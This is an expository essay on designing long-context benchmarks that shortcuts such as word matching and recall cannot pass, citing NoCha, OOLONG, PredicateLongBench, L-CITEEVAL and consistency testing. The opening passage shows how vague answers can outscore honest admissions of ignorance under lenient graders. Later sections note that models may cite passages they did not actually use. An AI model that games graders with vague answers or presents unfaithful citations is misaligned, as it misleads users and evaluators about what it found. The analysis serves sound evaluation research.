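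Over a whole test, grading errors can rank a useless system above a useful one. A system that answers 60% of the questions correctly and says it doesn't know the rest would score 60%. One that answers every question vaguely and gets none right would score about 63%, so a developer who looked only at the scores would choose the second system.

A vague answer would serve users poorly because it hides the fact that the system found nothing. Many researchers leave out LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which are the ones where declining to answer would be correct.

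These calculations show only that an incentive exists. Developers could check whether their own systems respond to it by counting vague answers and refusals separately for each version they compare. Subtracting marks for wrong answers would discourage guessing, but vague answers would keep their advantage as long as the grader counts them as correct.

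## Question designs that matching alone cannot pass

Even a perfect grader has to accept a right answer that a model reached by matching words or remembering the news. Some test makers have therefore changed the questions so that a model relying on such shortcuts will usually answer wrongly, though each design blocks only some of them.

### True claims and their false twins

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, asked people to write pairs of claims about recent novels they had read. One claim in each pair is true, and the other is nearly identical but false, about the same event or character. A model receives the whole book with one claim and decides whether the claim is true. It judges the other claim in a separate request and gets credit only if both verdicts are right. The test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, which average 127,000 tokens.

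A pair for the transport report might be "The Harwick tunnel ended up costing £438 million" and the same sentence with £412 million. Both figures occur in the report, so finding a claim's words there doesn't show that it is true. A model that accepts any claim whose words it can find would accept both and get no credit. One that stops at page 41 would get both wrong.

A model that guesses at random gets both claims in a pair right 25% of the time, so that is the chance score. A model that always answers "true" gets half of the individual claims right but scores zero, because it gets one claim in every pair wrong. A tendency to give both claims the same answer may be why all five open models scored below chance, between 3.9% and 22.5%.

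The commercial models did better. They didn't all judge the same pairs, because some books were too long for some models and the Gemini models refused to process others. The last column is therefore the fairer comparison.

| Model | Pairs right, of all it judged | Pairs right, of 354 that all six judged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 58.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 48.3% |
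| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 35.0% |

These models are all from 2024, so the scores are now historical.

Karpinska and colleagues report human accuracy of 97.4%, because other readers of six of the books agreed with 148 of 152 labels. That figure is for single claims, so it can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 55.8%, which is the share of pairs where it got both claims right. The gap is large on either measure. If the 152 claims formed 76 pairs and each disagreement fell in a different pair, people got 94.7% of the pairs right. GPT-4o's accuracy on single claims was at most 77.9%, which it would reach only if it got one claim right in every pair it failed.

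The pairs make a lucky or biased verdict less likely to earn credit, and using recent books makes memory less useful. Recent books offer less protection as new models train on them or on reviews of them, so the researchers planned to add new novels and kept most of the pairs private. A model could also score higher if the false claim sounds less likely than the true one, which testing it without the document would reveal.

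NoCha does not always require a model to use much of the book. Readers classified 121 of its pairs and found that one or two sentences were enough to settle 12.4%, a longer passage was enough for 39.7%, and the remaining 47.9% needed reasoning over the whole book. Models averaged 59.8% on the pairs that depend on a sentence or two and 41.6% on those that need the whole book. Even 59.8% is low, considering that GPT-4 Turbo had scored 100% on a plain needle test of similar length. Evidently, a question about one or two sentences becomes hard when the false claim closely resembles the true one.

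Word matching also remains useful for finding the right part of the book. Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the excerpts that a word-matching search ranked highest for each claim. With 5 excerpts it scored 28.9% on the shared pairs, close to chance. With 50 excerpts, about 14,000 words or a seventh of an average book in the test, it scored 51.0%, and with the whole book it scored 58.2%. The model still had to judge the claim after the search found the text, and its judgement wasn't always sound, since models often gave inaccurate explanations for correct verdicts.

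### Questions that need the whole text

If the answer depends on every part of a text, no single passage can reveal it. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) builds such questions from simple classification exercises, such as deciding whether a short text is positive or negative. The synthetic part of the test fills a long text with these examples, each with a date and a user number. The model must then find which label is most common, how many examples have a given label, or how the labels changed after a certain date. The labels do not appear in the text, so the model has to work them out before counting.

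Each example is easy by itself. The researchers deleted any example that two modest models both got wrong, and these made up at most 0.635% of any dataset. The difficulty comes from finding the relevant examples and combining the results. At 128,000 tokens, most models scored below 50%. Gemini 3 Pro clearly led on shorter synthetic texts, but at 256,000 tokens it scored about the same as Claude Sonnet.

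A second part of the test uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell in many episodes by hand, and the questions cover totals and trends over 1 to 24 episodes, or up to 1.3 million tokens. The transcripts can't be split into independent examples as easily, because players may discuss one spell for several minutes or revise an event later.

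Sampling is still a possible shortcut. A model that labels a tenth of the examples can often tell which label is most common, and with only two labels it can guess. Exact counts are harder to estimate, but the test gives partial credit for them:

score = 0.75^|y − ŷ|

Here y is the true count and ŷ is the model's. An error of 1 scores 0.75, and an error of 3 scores 0.42. The score depends only on the absolute error, so a model that is 3% off scores 0.42 when the true count is 100 and almost nothing when it is 1,000. Some of the decline in scores on longer texts may therefore come from the formula rather than from worse reading.

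Models also fail when they run out of tokens before answering. DeepSeek-R1 beat o4-mini on the transcripts but scored below random guessing on the synthetic part. Bertsch and colleagues had a language model classify 2,400 of DeepSeek-R1's responses, and 56.3% contained no answer. The model apparently used up its tokens trying to label every example in writing. About a quarter of the responses included debate over whether the task was feasible. Gemini's interface returns nothing when a response exceeds the limit, and the test scores that as zero. That score doesn't show that the model misread the text, although the user still gets no answer.

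Pan and Williams (2025), in *Context Is Not Comprehension*, also ask for values that the text never states. They turn a nested calculation into a story of about 10,000 tokens. In one example, an engineer receives one crate of parts, then two more, and records the sum as "Daily Cell Intake". Later the story requires the larger of the daily intake and the number four. The number three never appears, so a model has to calculate it and keep track of what it stands for.

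| Model | Bare calculation | Same calculation in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 55.3% |
| o4-mini | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.7% | 25.1% |

The stories contain the same calculations as the bare versions, so difficulty with arithmetic can't explain the drop. Unclear stories might explain part of it, since language models wrote the stories and did most of the checking. The final answer can also be a number that appears in the text, as in the crate example, where the larger value is four. A model that picks a prominent number will therefore sometimes be right.

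### What makes exhaustive questions hard

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* isolates what makes whole-text tasks difficult. Given a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings (128,000 tokens), the model has to find five consecutive strings that are in alphabetical order. The variants change the request or add decoys, which are alphabetical runs of five with one neighbouring pair swapped. The table shows accuracy at each model's high reasoning setting.

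| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a run of five | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest run | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find a run of five among 8 scattered decoys | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Find a run of five with the 8 decoys beside it | 98% | 70% | 64% |

Accuracy falls steeply when a model has to find the longest run instead of a run of five, even though the text isn't any longer. The model can stop at the first run of five it finds, but to identify the longest run it has to rule out every alternative. Decoys next to the right answer do almost no harm, presumably because the model can find that region and compare the candidates there. When the decoys are scattered, the model has to check each one carefully and reject it.

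The near-total failure with scattered decoys seems to depend on the artificial strings. When the lists came from real documents, scattered decoys lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 61% to 49%. They did not lower the other two models' scores, but those were only 36% and 6% to begin with.

Most failures again came from the output limit, which was normally 16,000 tokens. Raising it to 128,000 increased GPT 5.4's success rate at finding a run of five from 62% to 92%. But even with the higher limit, the model succeeded only 10% of the time when the strings were shortened so that 60,000 fit in a text with the same number of tokens. The number of items to check can therefore matter more than a text's length in tokens.

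Tests like this block matching by making every candidate look alike, but the strings have no meaning to comprehend, and a short program could solve every version. The results are better evidence of how thoroughly a model checks a text than of whether it understands an annual report. They are relevant to a question such as "Does the report ever withdraw this figure?", which a model can answer "no" only after checking all 300 pages.

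### Answers that must cite their evidence

Another approach keeps ordinary questions but requires the model to show where its answer comes from. In *L-CITEEVAL*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) divided texts of up to 48,000 tokens into numbered passages and asked for a citation after every statement. They scored answers and citations separately. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another checked whether the cited passages supported each statement and whether any were irrelevant.

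The eight open models in the study gave answers almost as good as those of the three commercial models, but their citations were much worse. Tang and colleagues infer that open models tend to answer from what they learned in training. Another possible explanation is that the models use the right passage but cite the wrong number, because citing is a separate skill.

Banerjee and colleagues applied a stricter rule. They numbered every line and gave full credit only if the answer was right and the model cited every line marked as evidence. They tested this on 50 questions that each needed two to four facts from different news articles. The models received those articles and 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in total.

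| Model | Right answer | Right answer with all evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 28% |

Most of the right answers came without complete evidence, which an ordinary test would not show. The last column probably understates how well the models used the text, though, because news articles often repeat each other and a model gets no credit for citing a different line that states the same fact.

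The rule can also be too lenient. In another condition, GPT-5 saw only the four excerpts a search ranked highest. It earned full credit on 34% of the questions, although the excerpts contained all the needed facts for only 14%. A fact the search missed had no line number, so the scoring didn't require the model to cite it. In at least 10 of the 50 cases, the model got credit for a right answer and complete evidence although the excerpts lacked part of the evidence. It may have known the missing fact or guessed.

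### Evidence that contradicts common knowledge

One way to stop a model from answering from memory is to make the text contradict common knowledge. Banerjee and colleagues hid two sentences in a long text from NoLiMa, one stating that a character is lactose intolerant and the other that black coffee is made by brewing coffee beans in steamed whole milk. A model that follows the text should conclude that this character can't drink black coffee. A second pair of sentences described a vegan and falafel that contains minced lamb.

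The comparison used true statements, such as "a cappuccino contains steamed milk." Averaged over the models, right answers fell from 76.2% with true statements to 69.2% with false ones, and right answers with complete citations fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model whose answers got no worse, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped about 16 points.

In Banerjee and colleagues' averages, the gap between the two scores narrows slightly when the text contradicts world knowledge, from 26.3 points to 25.2, although they write that it widens. The contradiction therefore seems to have hurt answers and citations about equally. Part of the seven-point drop could come from a difference in form, since only the true statements are spoken by a character.

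A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the strange claim about coffee, because only one character in the text has a dietary restriction and a model could name that person without it. Citations suggest that some models ignore the statement about the food. When that statement was true, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the character 64.6% of the time and the sentence about the food 21.4% of the time, while GPT-5 cited both in more than 95% of cases. A model can reasonably leave out a true statement, though, because its training already covers what is in a cappuccino. Adding a character with a different restriction, such as a nut allergy, would make guessing from one sentence less reliable.

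### Whether a citation shows that the passage was used

A correct citation shows that the model could identify the right passage, but not that the passage produced the answer. Suppose a model learned from news articles in its training data that the Harwick tunnel cost £438 million. It can search the report for that figure, find a literal match on page 263 and cite that page. The citation would be correct, and a reader could use it to check the answer, but the model would have given the same answer without the page. Banerjee and colleagues themselves warn that a citation doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning.

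Conversely, in He and colleagues' experiment with figurative expressions, DeepSeek V4 Pro could identify the scene that should have settled an expression's meaning and still chose the usual one.

To find out whether the answer depends on the cited passage, a tester has to edit the number on page 263 and see whether the answer changes. This takes two runs per question instead of one, and someone has to check that no other page implies the old number.

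### Where models succeed

In some demanding tests, models have reliably combined facts from different parts of a text. Banerjee and colleagues also wrote ten questions that each require two such facts. For example, one line says that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand, another says that the company is based in Mumbai, and the question asks which wearable came from a company in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly in texts of up to a million characters. Matching helps to find the two lines, because the question shares words with both and the other lines are about different things, but neither line alone is enough to answer it.

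A harder task comes from literary criticism. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) removed the quotation from each of 292 passages in which a critic quotes a novel. The model gets the passage and the full novel, and must supply the missing quotation. On 40 of these passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right quotation 62.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% for a human expert. It took 45 seconds per passage on average, and the expert took 12 minutes.

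An embedding model, which matches by overall similarity, ranked the right quotation first only 4.5% of the time. On the full set, scores rose from 38.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 64.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The result doesn't establish that the model reads novels better than experts do. The model got 25 of the 40 passages correct and the expert got 22, a difference that could easily be chance. The expert was one of the two researchers, who had read the novels and could search the text. The novels are famous, such as *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and a model may remember their best-known lines. Thai and Iyyer flagged quotations that GPT-4 could at least partly produce without the novel, but kept them in the test.

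Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave long answers. Despite a five-sentence limit, they averaged 3.0 times the length of the true quotation, compared with 2.1 times for the expert's answers. The grader checked for overlap with the true quotation, so a longer excerpt was more likely to include it.

One failure looks much like an error caused by matching. A critic writes that Chillingworth, the villain of *The Scarlet Letter*, cannot shake off "certain articles of dress and look" and belongs in melodrama. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 all chose a passage describing his clothes and uneven shoulders, but the critic had quoted the moment when "a writhing horror" crosses his face. The expert considered both passages and picked the correct one because it was more melodramatic.

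In another case, the expert and Gemini chose the same plausible sentence from *Frankenstein*, and the grader marked both wrong because the critic had quoted a different one. Some of the missing 37.5% may therefore be good evidence not included in the reference answer.

### Asking the same thing several times

These tests usually ask each question once, so a lucky answer counts as much as a reliable one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models give right answers consistently. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test does not use long documents, but its method would work with them.

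*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark with 136 families of four questions, each made up of an original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success within a family, the same models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score.

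The drop sounds dramatic but is roughly what simple arithmetic predicts. If a model answers each question correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right with probability

0.97⁴ = 0.885

The measured average is a little lower than 88.5%, so the best models' few errors are scattered over many families instead of concentrated in a few hard ones. The result doesn't show that rewording itself confuses these models. The scatter still matters to someone who relies on a model every day, because nobody can predict which easy question it will get wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so such errors are probably less frequent in text alone.

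Requiring a model to answer four questions correctly in a long-document test would make guessing unlikely to succeed. A model that guesses among four options gets one question right 25% of the time and all four right 0.4% of the time. This requirement would also expose a model that finds the relevant page only when the question happens to contain the right word.

However, rewording the question or moving the note within the report would not expose a shortcut that works every time. A model that remembers £438 million from the news gives that answer to every version. Some variants have to change the correct answer to catch it. NoCha's pairs are the simplest example, since a model can't get credit by giving the same verdict twice.

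Such a test also needs a very reliable grader, because the grader can err on any of the four answers in a family. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, and its errors are independent, a model that answers everything correctly would fail about 19% of the families.
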